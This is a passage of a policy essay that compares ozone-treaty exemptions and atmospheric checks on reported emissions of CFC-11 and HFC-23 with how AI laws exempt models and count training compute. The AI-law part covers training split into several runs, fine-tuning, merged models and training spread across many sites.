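Fumigation stops invasive pests, which can do damage for decades once established. Countries try to keep out pests such as the khapra beetle, which eats stored grain, and the brown marmorated stink bug, which attacks many crops. NAPPO argues that, for some products, no other method is both as effective as methyl bromide and commercially viable for large volumes. It also notes that use stayed at about 10,000 tonnes while world agricultural trade grew, so the amount used per unit of trade may have fallen.

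The need for quick treatment strengthens the case for exempting quarantine. An inspector who finds a dangerous beetle in a container cannot wait for the next annual meeting. A cap would cause a similar problem because nobody knows in advance how many infested shipments will arrive. A country that had used up its allowance by October would have to turn cargo away or let the pest in.

These are good reasons to allow rapid treatment of quarantine pests, but they don't support everything the exemption covers. Routine treatment of the same exports every year is predictable, and a government could justify it in advance. For emergencies, the members already had as a model their 1997 decision to let a country use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide and explain the use afterwards.

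The case for the exemption is weakest for pre-shipment use, which targets common pests that the importing country usually already has. TEAP finds that several alternatives work at least as well as methyl bromide for this use, and suggests restricting the exemption to quarantine. It cannot say how much methyl bromide that would save, because countries report a single total for quarantine and pre-shipment use.

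The pressure to cut quarantine use of methyl bromide now comes largely from outside the ozone treaty. Several countries are lowering the limit on workers' exposure from 5 parts per million to 1, and many ports lack room for the larger safety zones this requires. The only American producer plans to stop making the gas at the end of 2026. Meanwhile, scrutiny under the treaty is easing. In November 2026 its members reduced the methyl bromide committee's regular reporting to once every two years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

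### Exemptions by purpose in AI law

AI laws also exempt some models and systems because of who uses them or why. Nearly all of these exemptions resemble the one for quarantine use more than the one for critical use. The table is based on the legal texts.

| Exemption | Case-by-case review | End |
|---|---|---|
| EU: systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | No | None |
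| EU: models and systems made solely for scientific research | No | None |
| EU: research, testing and development before release | No | When the model or system goes on the market or into use |
| EU: free and open-source models, from some documentation duties | No | When the model counts as one with systemic risk |
| EU: general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | No | August 2027 |
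| EU: urgent use of a high-risk system before its assessment is complete | Yes | After a limited period |
| South Korea: AI used only for defence or national security | Not in the act itself | None |
| New York (June 2025 text): universities doing academic research | No | None |

The EU exemption for urgent use is the closest to the critical-use exemption. An authority may approve a specific system for reasons such as public security or protecting life, but only after a justified request and while the normal assessment is under way. The European Commission and other member countries can object. The exemption applies to systems in sensitive fields such as policing and medicine, not to models that cross a compute threshold.

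Nobody has to apply for the other exemptions or show that a regulated model would be inadequate. The Commission must evaluate the whole AI Act by August 2029 and every four years after that, but the open-ended exemptions continue unless legislators change them. Countries report how many tonnes of methyl bromide they use for quarantine, but developers do not have to report how much computation the exemptions cover, so outsiders can't tell whether that amount is growing.

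Some of the EU exemptions are strictly limited. The defence exemption covers only exclusive use, so a system sold to both an army and a police force is still subject to the Act. It also applies to systems, not general-purpose models, so a company that sells a model to the public gets no exemption by also selling it to a defence ministry. The open-source exemption doesn't cover models classed as having systemic risk, whose developers have the same duties whether or not they publish the parameters.

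The exemption for research before release is harder to police. A developer that plans a release still has to notify the Commission early, but a company that keeps a model for its own use may be able to avoid the Act's duties. Recital 97 suggests that a model used only for internal processes is not on the market, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A powerful model that helps a company do AI research might stay exempt for years. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally and send summaries to the state.

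A legislature could borrow the critical-use procedure for research models over a threshold. A university might apply to train one model with up to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, explain why a smaller or already regulated model would not suffice, and receive a twelve-month exemption. The ordinary duties would begin when the exemption expired if the university did not reapply. With only tens of models above the EU threshold, reviewers would probably have fewer cases than the about 140 methyl bromide nominations for 2005.

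Defence ministries could not publish their reasons, but officials with security clearance could review them, and the government could publish the total computation exempted each year. Secrecy would still remove much of the outside pressure that public nominations created.

When a critical-use exemption lapsed, growers could no longer buy newly made methyl bromide for that use. An end date on an exemption for an open model would have little effect, because downloaded copies would stay in circulation. A regulator would therefore have to review the case for an exemption before the model is released.

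## Adding up separate training runs

A law that counts every kind of training computation can still miss a powerful model if it counts each training run separately. Compute thresholds usually apply to the computation used to train a model, so someone has to decide which computation belongs to which model.

A training run is a stretch of training that starts with one set of parameters and ends with another. Its endpoint is largely a convention. Developers regularly save the parameters in a file called a checkpoint so that they can resume if a chip fails. They can also stop at a checkpoint, release the model and resume months later with new data. The calculations are the same either way. Erben and colleagues warn that it is becoming less clear what counts as a single run as developers train continuously or in many stages.

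Suppose a developer trains the same parameters in three successive runs of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each run is somewhat larger than the one in Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), which describes a public project to train a model with 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each is also well below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Together they are above it:

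3 × (4 × 10²⁴) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This model never crosses the threshold if the law counts each run separately, but it crosses halfway through the third run if the law adds up the compute from successive runs that train the same parameters. The same problem arises when a developer enlarges a trained model, combines models that it trained separately, or spreads one run over several sites or companies.

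### Training the same parameters again

Under the EU guidelines, if one provider carries out all three runs, they count toward the same total. The European Commission also counts work that contractors or others do on the provider's behalf. A provider that planned all three runs from the start would know that the total would cross the threshold, so it would have to notify the Commission at that point.

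If the compute total never resets, some models will eventually cross the threshold even though they have barely changed. If a company trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then used 5 × 10²² FLOP a month to keep its knowledge up to date, the model would cross the threshold after 20 months. The company could still argue that its model was not among the most advanced.

California's SB 53 also adds later training to the original total, so three runs of 4 × 10²⁵ operations would cross its threshold of 10²⁶. Executive Order 14110 left open whether later training counted. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, SB 1047 apparently counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already over 10²⁶, so a developer could have added 5 × 10²⁵ operations to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ and stayed outside the bill, despite a total of 1.4 × 10²⁶.

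### Fifteen per cent or one third

A rule that counted all later training by anyone would cover a huge number of minor changes. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggested that the American order should count fine-tuning only when it exceeded 15 per cent of the original training compute.

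They based this figure on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute. In the experiments they used, the loss varied by about 1 per cent by chance, so they looked for a 2 per cent fall to be 95 per cent sure of a real improvement. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, the compute has to grow by a factor of

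0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 per cent, which they rounded up to 15.

Two simplifications in this calculation suggest that 15 per cent is too low for a general improvement. First, scaling laws of this kind normally include a floor, a part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and the power applies only to the rest. If the floor made up 80 per cent of the loss, a 2 per cent fall in the total would be a 10 per cent fall in the rest, and the developer would need about twice the compute. Second, the formula describes models whose size and data grow together, whereas further training of the same parameters adds only data. For a single skill, however, 15 per cent may be far too high. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pretraining compute.

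The EU uses its one-third line for a different purpose, to indicate when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with duties of its own. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly, but it doesn't explain how it derived the figure. The line is an indicator, not a strict test. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that whether a change is significant depends on the case.

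Neither percentage means much until the law specifies what it is a percentage of. If four companies work on a model in turn, and each adds 30 per cent to the compute of the version it receives, the total compute grows by a factor of 1.3⁴, or about 2.9.

| Company | Compute added, in FLOP | New total | Addition as a share of the first model's compute | All additions so far as a share of the first model's compute |
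|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original provider | – | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | – | – |
| First modifier | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 39% | 69% |
| Third | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 8.8 × 10²⁴ | 51% | 120% |
| Fourth | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.14 × 10²⁵ | 66% | 186% |

Pistillo and Villalobos would add up the fine-tuning, whether it happens "in one instance or in the aggregate". All of it would count here, since the first addition alone exceeds 15 per cent. Four additions of 5 per cent would also count once their sum exceeded 15 per cent.

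The EU guidelines compare a modification with "the original model" and do not mention successive modifications. If the original model is the version each company received, no company passes the one-third threshold, but if it is the first model in the chain, the second modifier does. The guidelines require a provider to count the computation behind any parameters it reuses, which would put the final model over 10²⁵. However, on the first reading, none of the modifiers is a provider, so none has to count that earlier computation. The Commission could still designate the model as one with systemic risk if it learned of the model's capabilities.

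When a modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace the line with a fixed amount, which is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²², for a model not classed as having systemic risk. The first modifier used 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than this, so it would become a provider if the original developer had kept the total secret, but not if the developer had published it.

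A drafter could close the gap by requiring each company to pass on a running total of compute with the model. All the compute added since the last version that had a responsible provider would then be compared with the compute of that version. In the table, the additions would reach 69 per cent with the second modifier, which would take on the duties. The count of additions would restart from its version, while the running total would continue to grow.

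### Enlarging a trained model

In model expansion, a developer uses the parameters of a small trained model as part of a larger one, then trains the larger model. The larger model learns faster than a new model of the same size because part of it is already trained. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues expanded a smaller model into one with 9 billion parameters in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026). The expanded model matched comparable models that other developers had trained conventionally.

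If the law treats an enlarged model as new, the compute used to train the smaller model it was built from is not counted. Drafters can prevent this by requiring developers to count the compute used to train all reused parameters, as the EU does, whatever the finished model's size or name.

Expansion can also reduce the total compute needed to train a model. Pistillo and Villalobos collect estimates of savings from 20 to 76 per cent. The highest estimate comes from an image model, and the same method saved 39 and 60 per cent on two small language models. If expansion saves 50 per cent, an expanded model trained with a total of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained from scratch with 1.8 × 10²⁵. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore halve the EU threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ for expanded models, or lower it to 2 × 10²⁴ to be cautious.

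This second proposal is harder to justify. Once the count includes the small model, no computation is missing, and expansion is just one of several more efficient ways to train. The others get no special threshold. A regulator who gave one to expansion would have to keep estimating its savings, which vary widely. Developers would also switch to whichever efficient method had no special threshold. Reviewing the general threshold as training becomes more efficient would be simpler.

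### Combining separately trained models

Developers can merge models by averaging their parameters. Erben and colleagues say that some developers routinely train several branches of a model in parallel and merge them. The EU guidelines count the compute used to train all the merged parameters, but someone adding it up carelessly would count some of it more than once.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, makes three copies, trains each for another 1.5 × 10²⁴ on different data, and merges them. Each branch has a total of 7.5 × 10²⁴, and three times that is 2.25 × 10²⁵. But the developer carried out the shared training only once, so the correct total is

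6 × 10²⁴ + 3 × (1.5 × 10²⁴) = 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The law should therefore say that each operation counts once.

Some ways of combining models keep their parameters separate. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned describes a "mixture of agents" in which several models take one another's answers as input before producing a final one. Six openly available models combined in this way beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbot answers. Harned finds it unclear how compute thresholds would apply to the combination.

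If each of the six models had taken 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, their total would be 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That total would be a poor measure of a combined system that does somewhat better on a chat test. Counting this way would also cover any product that passes text between several modest models. The improvement comes from extra computation at inference, so testing the combined system makes more sense than adding up the training compute of its parts.

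### One run at several sites

Chips normally exchange updates many times a second during training, so developers put them close together. Newer methods need far less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model separately for a while, then sends the others a compressed record of how its parameters changed. All the sites average these changes, apply the result to their copies and continue training.

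*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports using a method of this kind to train a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, usually with eight Nvidia B200 chips each. In each round they trained for 20 minutes and spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were working 94.5 per cent of the time. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on almost twice as much text. The new model did slightly worse than Llama 2 on several other tests.

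*Agora* (2026), a paper from the company Pluralis Research, divides the model itself among participants, so nobody ever holds all the parameters. The table applies the 6 × N × D formula to four models trained over the internet.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute, in FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved, up to about 14 at a time |
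| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Open to anyone, at least 70 in all |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Open to anyone, 330 machines over 40 days |

Large companies can use much faster connections between their own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions. In the paper's tests, models trained with the method averaged 64.1 per cent on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4 per cent for conventional training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible, far larger run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build bigger single sites first. Developers would spread out training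 mainly to get enough electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that five gigawatts are hard to find in one place and easier to find across several counties or states.

None of this changes a compute total that ignores location. The Commission's hardware formula gives the same result whether the chips are in one building or on four continents. Covenant-72B exceeds the EU's 10²³ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, even though the average participant contributed only about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

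Spreading a run across several sites can even push it over a threshold. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that, with one common method, going from one site to eight hurts performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of about six. A developer who could train a model at one site with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might need 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to get the same performance using eight. Google DeepMind's result suggests that newer methods lose less.

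The count does become vulnerable if the law covers only training at a single site. According to Harned, one provision of Executive Order 14110, on models that could aid cyberattacks, applied only if the training took place in a single data centre with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Two linked sites of 6 × 10¹⁹ each would have exceeded that capacity together, but neither would have qualified alone. SB 1047 used the same capacity figure without requiring a single data centre.

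Deciding who is responsible for a shared training run is harder than adding up its compute. When a consortium has a model developed and puts it on the market, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though sometimes the consortium itself may be. This works if a company organises the run and releases the model under its own name, but less well if strangers join through a public network and nobody has the complete model. A law could hold responsible whoever sets up the run or offers the model to users, since a definition based on possessing all the parameters might apply to nobody.

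### Would splitting defeat the thresholds?

Dean Ball argued that customers could evade a compute threshold by dividing a training run among data centres, in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Ball's main example was a proposed rule that would make data centres check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a large model. Customers who wanted to avoid the check would know exactly how much they could use at each site, and could stay under the limit by using three or four data centres, or many more. Ball did not expect the leading companies to do this, but worried about other actors. It was also uncertain then whether anyone could train one model across data centres with different owners or kinds of chip.

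Developers have since done both, but on a small scale. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU threshold. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used roughly a thousandth of the compute of the largest models, and that their compute was growing about twentyfold a year. At that rate, runs could grow from the size of Covenant-72B to almost 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Folding@home, the biggest volunteer computing project to date, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak. But Epoch AI doubts that such networks will catch up with the leading companies this decade.

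Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that training a frontier model is too expensive to hide. Only a handful of developers can afford it, and a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it, because the company would probably be caught.

This reply is more convincing for California's threshold than for the EU's. Harned cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that training a model costs $70 million to $100 million at 10²⁶ FLOP but only $7 million to $10 million at 10²⁵. Many more organisations can afford the lower cost, and computing has become cheaper since. The reply also assumes that evasion requires lying. If a law counts each run or site separately, a developer can split the work and report every part truthfully.

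Ball's argument is therefore strongest against limits on individual data centres. It does not show that counting a model's total training compute is a mistake. However, a training run spread across several data centres is harder to detect, which makes reported compute harder to check.

There appears to be no documented case of a developer splitting its training to avoid an AI rule. Pistillo and Villalobos present their loopholes as possibilities, and the internet projects in the table clearly had another reason to spread out, which was to pool chips no participant could afford alone. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026 and most companies keep their training totals secret.

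### A yearly total for each developer

A chemical maker gains nothing by splitting production, because the Montreal Protocol caps the whole country's yearly total. If the cap is 1,000 ODP-weighted tonnes, ten factories that make 150 tonnes each put the country 500 tonnes over, whoever owns them. Delaying some production until January does not help for long, since it uses up part of the next year's allowance.

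A cap on each developer's yearly training compute would work similarly. The three runs of 4 × 10²⁴ would add up to 1.2 × 10²⁵ without anyone having to decide whether they produced one model or three. The total would also include compute used for enlarged models, merged branches, training at scattered sites, and a large teacher model that the developer never released.

But a company that trained twelve unrelated models with 10²⁴ FLOP each would have the same total without building a powerful one. Under a company-wide cap, safety research that involves training would also compete with new products for the same allowance. If the cap included inference, a company could exceed it just by gaining customers. If it excluded inference, regulators would again have to decide how to treat the inference that developers use in reinforcement learning and to generate training data.

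The yearly reset also means that the limit restricts how fast a developer can train a model, but not the model's total training compute, because parameters carry over from one year to the next. A developer that used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year would stay under a yearly limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and still have a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years.

Companies could also divide the work among subsidiaries, so the law would have to add up the compute used by firms under common control. Even then, it might not cover an open network like Covenant-72B's, in which each participant uses little compute, unless it attributed the whole run to the coordinator.

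A yearly total seems more useful as a trigger for reporting than as a cap. A developer that exceeded a set total would list all its training and show which runs shared parameters, and the regulator would apply the safety threshold to each model's full total. New York's original bill and California's law already use company-wide spending or revenue to decide which developers have heavier duties. Outsiders can also estimate some company-wide figures. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Regulators cannot work out the number of training operations from spending, but they can identify which companies are large enough to be worth asking about their training.

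## Checking reported production against the atmosphere

A regulator can use spending figures to decide which company to question, but not to check whether its answers are true. The Montreal Protocol also depends on self-reported figures. According to UNEP's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025), 194 of 198 members had reported their 2024 data by the end of October 2025. The other four (Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland, and Sao Tome and Principe) are not significant producers of controlled chemicals, so inaccurate reports are a bigger worry than missing ones.

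Scientists can test the reports because most of these gases eventually reach the air. They make a top-down estimate of emissions from measurements of the atmosphere and a bottom-up estimate from reported production and assumed leak rates. If the two differ by more than their margins of error, there is a mistake in the reports, the leak rates or the scientists' understanding of the atmosphere.

### From a concentration to a tonnage

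Long-lived gases spread around the world within a few years, so a handful of stations far from any factory can measure the global average. In *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026), Martin Vollmer of the Swiss research institute Empa explains that scientists can calculate from a gas's lifetime how fast its concentration should fall without new emissions, and that if it falls more slowly, someone is still emitting it.

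The calculation has four steps:

1. Remote stations measure the concentration in parts per trillion (ppt), the number of molecules of the gas in every trillion molecules of air.
2. A model converts the concentration to a total mass. The atmosphere contains about 1.77 × 10²⁰ moles of air, a mole being a fixed number of molecules, so 1 ppt is 1.77 × 10⁸ moles. A mole of carbon tetrachloride weighs 153.8 grams, which makes 1 ppt about 27,200 tonnes.
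3. Dividing the total mass by the lifetime gives the amount that disappears in a year.
4. Emissions are whatever must have entered the air to produce the observed change:

Emissions = yearly change in mass + (mass ÷ lifetime)

For carbon tetrachloride, rounded recent values are a concentration of 75 ppt, a fall of 1 ppt a year and a lifetime of 30 years:

Mass: 75 × 27,200 = 2.04 million tonnes

Yearly loss: 2,040,000 ÷ 30 = 68,000 tonnes

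Yearly change: −27,200 tonnes

Emissions: 68,000 − 27,200 ≈ 41,000 tonnes a year

Without emissions, the concentration would have fallen by 2.5 ppt instead of 1. The 41,000 tonnes are the missing 1.5 ppt.

This version treats the atmosphere as one well-mixed box. Researchers commonly use a twelve-box model, which allows for differences between hemispheres and altitudes. Comparing concentrations in the two hemispheres is also a useful check. Most factories are in the north and air takes about a year to cross the equator, so higher emissions widen the gap between northern and southern concentrations.

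### Tracing a gas to a region

Finding the source requires monitoring stations closer to industry. One of the most important is Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju. Its instruments measure clean background air when the wind blows from the open ocean, but the chemical's concentration rises for hours or days when the wind comes from an industrial region.

A weather model traces each sample of air back along its path and calculates how much a tonne emitted in each place would have raised the reading. Researchers then look for the emissions that best reproduce all the readings. In a made-up example with two regions, let a and b be their emissions in thousands of tonnes a year. On Monday, the wind comes mainly from the first region and the reading is 9 ppt above background. On Tuesday, it comes mainly from the second and the reading is 6 ppt above:

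2a + 0.5b = 9

0.5a + 2b = 6

The only solution is a = 4 and b = 2, so the first region emits 4,000 tonnes a year and the second 2,000. Real studies use thousands of readings and hundreds of map squares, and they usually need a starting guess about where the emissions are. Errors in the modelled winds cause errors in the estimated emissions. A region whose air rarely reaches a station hardly affects the readings, so its estimate stays close to the starting guess.

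### Carbon tetrachloride: a gap with errors on both sides

For years, scientists found far more carbon tetrachloride in the air than reported production could explain. Part of the discrepancy came from the lifetime. Sunlight destroys the gas in the stratosphere, and oceans and soils also absorb some. Each process has its own lifetime, and the combined lifetime comes from adding their rates:

1 ÷ lifetime = 1 ÷ (air) + 1 ÷ (ocean) + 1 ÷ (soil)

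In the early 2010s, researchers put the lifetime of carbon tetrachloride at about 44 years for loss in the atmosphere, 94 for the ocean and 195 for soil, which gives a combined lifetime of 26 years. New measurements then showed that oceans and soils remove the gas much more slowly. The 2016 *SPARC Report on the Mystery of Carbon Tetrachloride* used about 210 years for the ocean and 375 for soil, which raises the combined lifetime to 33 years.

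At that time, the air contained about 85 ppt and the concentration was falling by about 1.1 ppt a year. The simple formula gives emissions of 59,000 tonnes a year for a 26-year lifetime and 40,000 for a 33-year lifetime. The new lifetime therefore reduced estimated emissions by almost a third, although actual emissions had not changed. Later work has lowered the lifetime to about 30 years.

The bottom-up estimate was also too low. Researchers narrowed the rest of the gap by raising the assumed feedstock leak rate to the 4.3 per cent that Reimann and colleagues use, so the closer match is not independent evidence for that rate.

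### CFC-11: a rise that old foam could not explain

For CFC-11, the first clue was a change in how fast the concentration was falling. In May 2018, a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. (Solomon and colleagues later put the rise at about 15,000.)

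The team considered two explanations other than new production. Changes in the winds that carry CFC-11 up to the stratosphere could have slowed its destruction, so the true rise in emissions might have been as little as half the estimate. But the difference in CFC-11 between the hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to new emissions in the north. Old insulating foam could also have been leaking CFC-11, but the amount left in the foam was shrinking, so the leakage should have been falling. New, unreported production was the most likely cause.

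The global stations could not show where the CFC-11 came from. In May 2019, Rigby and colleagues estimated from readings at Gosan and on Hateruma, a Japanese island near Taiwan, that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase made up at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise and came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. No other region with suitable stations showed a significant increase, but such stations covered only a small part of the world.

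The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, supported the finding in July 2018, when it reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had confirmed using CFC-11 to make foam. Its report helped establish what the gas was used for, which atmospheric measurements alone could not do.

CFC-11 emissions then fell quickly. Montzka's team estimated a drop of 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000, close to the 2008–2012 average. Park and colleagues (2021) found that eastern China's emissions had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes a year from their 2014–2017 level. They also found that the region's emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and of CFC-12, which the same process makes, had been unexpectedly high after 2013. Emissions of both fell a year or two before those of CFC-11. A halt in production would produce this pattern, unlike leaks from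 old foam, because foam makers would go on using and releasing CFC-11 for a while after factories stopped making it.

The effect on the ozone layer depends on how much CFC-11 the new foam contains. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* (Dhomse, Feng and colleagues, 2019) tests cases in which three to nine tonnes are stored in foam for every tonne that escapes at once. If 13,000 tonnes escaped immediately each year, another 39,000 to 117,000 tonnes a year would go into foam and leak out over decades.

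The table gives the year when the Antarctic ozone hole returns to its 1980 state in their model, with the same weather pattern repeated every year.

| Measure of the ozone hole | Full compliance | Unreported foam production, phased out over ten years | CFC-11 emissions stay at 67,000 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest ozone level | 2063 | 2065 | 2078 |
| Area of the hole | 2067 | 2069 | 2085 |
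| Mass of missing ozone | 2067 | 2069 | 2083 |

The last column is an extreme case because it holds total emissions at their 2002–2016 average indefinitely, whereas leaks from old foam should decline. The two-year delay is closer to what happened but may still be too long, because emissions fell much faster than the ten-year phase-out assumes. Weather matters more than either scenario. When Dhomse and colleagues repeated the unusual conditions of 2002, the area of the hole returned to its 1980 value in 2041.

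### HFC-23: reported destruction and observed emissions

A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, though it does not destroy ozone. Factories produce it unintentionally when they make HCFC-22. Under the 2016 Kigali Amendment, countries must destroy this by-product "to the extent practicable" and report what their factories emit.

Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*, give an average concentration of 36.8 ppt in 2023, up 0.97 ppt from the year before. One ppt of HFC-23 is about 12,400 tonnes, and its lifetime is 228 years, so the simple formula gives:

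Yearly change: 0.97 × 12,400 ≈ 12,000 tonnes

Yearly loss: (36.8 × 12,400) ÷ 228 ≈ 2,000 tonnes

Emissions: about 14,000 tonnes a year

Their fuller model gives 14,200, with an uncertainty of 700. An error in HFC-23's assumed lifetime cannot explain the gap, although such an error partly explained the one for carbon tetrachloride. Even if HFC-23 never broke down, the growth in its concentration would require 12,000 tonnes of emissions a year. A satellite instrument has also measured almost the same growth rate as the ground stations.

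The reported amounts are far smaller. The table shows the 2024 figures in the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026).

| HFC-23 | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Generated by HCFC and HFC factories, as reported | 23,809 |
| Emitted by those factories, as reported | 1,003 |
| Emitted by other known industrial sources, as estimated | About 500 to 2,500 |
| Total emissions worked out from the atmosphere | 14,000 ± 1,000 |

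If the reports are right, these factories kept about 96 per cent of their HFC-23 out of the air, mostly by destroying it. But if they caused all the observed emissions that other known sources cannot explain, they released about half of their HFC-23.

Top-down and bottom-up estimates of HFC-23 emissions differed by an average of only 700 tonnes a year from 1995 to 2014. The gap began to widen in 2015 and grew until 2018, while a few developing countries reported destroying much more HFC-23. It peaked at about 15,000 tonnes in 2019. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel has found no major new source that began after 2015. The timing suggests that the reported destruction may have been overstated, but a factory might also have generated more HFC-23 than it estimated, or an unknown source might have appeared at the same time.

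HFC-23 emissions fell from a peak of about 17,000 tonnes a year in 2018 and 2019 to about 14,000 in 2022, and have stayed at that level since. HCFC-22 production rose by 15 per cent between 2019 and 2023, so the fall in emissions suggests that factories improved their processes or destroyed more of the by-product.

Readings from Gosan put eastern China's emissions at 5,600 tonnes in 2023, while the government reported about 900 for the whole country. The difference of 4,700 tonnes is about 40 per cent of the global gap. Seven countries in north-western Europe together emitted about 150 tonnes, some 130 more than they had reported to the UN climate convention, while Australia's estimated emissions were slightly lower than reported.

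The regional estimates total 6,100 tonnes, which leaves about 8,100 tonnes with no known location. Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States have had no atmosphere-based estimates since 2019, but those five countries accounted for only about 7 per cent of reported HFC-23 generation, or 1,700 tonnes. Even if they had released all of it, more than 6,000 tonnes would still have no known location. That amount must come from parts of China or other countries that the stations do not observe well, from sources outside HCFC-22 production, or from factories that generate more than their governments report.

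The reports are uneven. China reported 48 tonnes of emissions from 19 factories in 2020 and 1,090 tonnes from 20 factories in 2021. India reported zero from five factories. The panel cannot fully explain the large differences in emissions per factory, and countries do not describe their methods in enough detail for the panel to tell whether they all measure the same thing. It concludes that the remaining difference of about 10,000 tonnes "cannot currently be explained", and questions whether the reports cover every source.

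The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that how to respond was already one of the more contentious issues at the November 2025 meeting. A year later, in Kigali, the members still had no explanation. The Ozone Secretariat reported that they encouraged one another to share emissions estimates based on atmospheric measurements, but only voluntarily.

### Why the same excess can be lawful or illegal

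If scientists found 10,000 tonnes of unexplained emissions, they could not tell from the global total alone whether the source was leaking feedstock, old equipment, a secret factory or a broken incinerator. Some of these sources are lawful, and whether others are depends on details that air samples can't show. For example, a country that releases HFC-23 may not be in breach if destroying it was not practicable, but it would be in breach if it filed a false report.

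Old stocks make the expected level of emissions uncertain. If the world's foam held 1.3 million tonnes of CFC-11, a yearly leak rate of 4 per cent instead of 3 would add 13,000 tonnes to annual emissions, as much as the unexpected rise. Dhomse and colleagues considered rates from 2.5 to 4.5 per cent plausible. Scientists could rule out old foam as the cause of the rise with some confidence only because emissions rose when they should have been falling. Secret production that kept emissions steady would have been much harder to recognise.

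Storage also delays detection, because instruments can measure only the gas that has escaped. A company could seal most of its illegal CFC-11 into foam, and little of it would reach the atmosphere for years. Even though a substantial amount escaped immediately, the rise in emissions was not reported in a publication until more than five years after it began.

Most of the unexpected delay in ozone recovery seems to have come from causes other than cheating. The 2006 assessment projected that ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine would return to their 1980 level in 2049, but the 2022 assessment moved the date to 2066. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* describes a study led by Megan Lickley that attributes part of this delay to revised chemical lifetimes and calculations, and much of the rest to lawfully produced chemicals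 used as feedstock or leaking from old equipment. Undocumented production also contributed, but Lickley considers the role of cheating minor.

### The missing stations

More monitoring stations near industrial regions would best address these uncertainties. They would help investigators tell a widespread small leak from one large source, and they could detect a local rise before it showed up in the global average. Several regions have no station, according to *Countries Discuss the HFC-23 Blind Spot and More* (2024), a report from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

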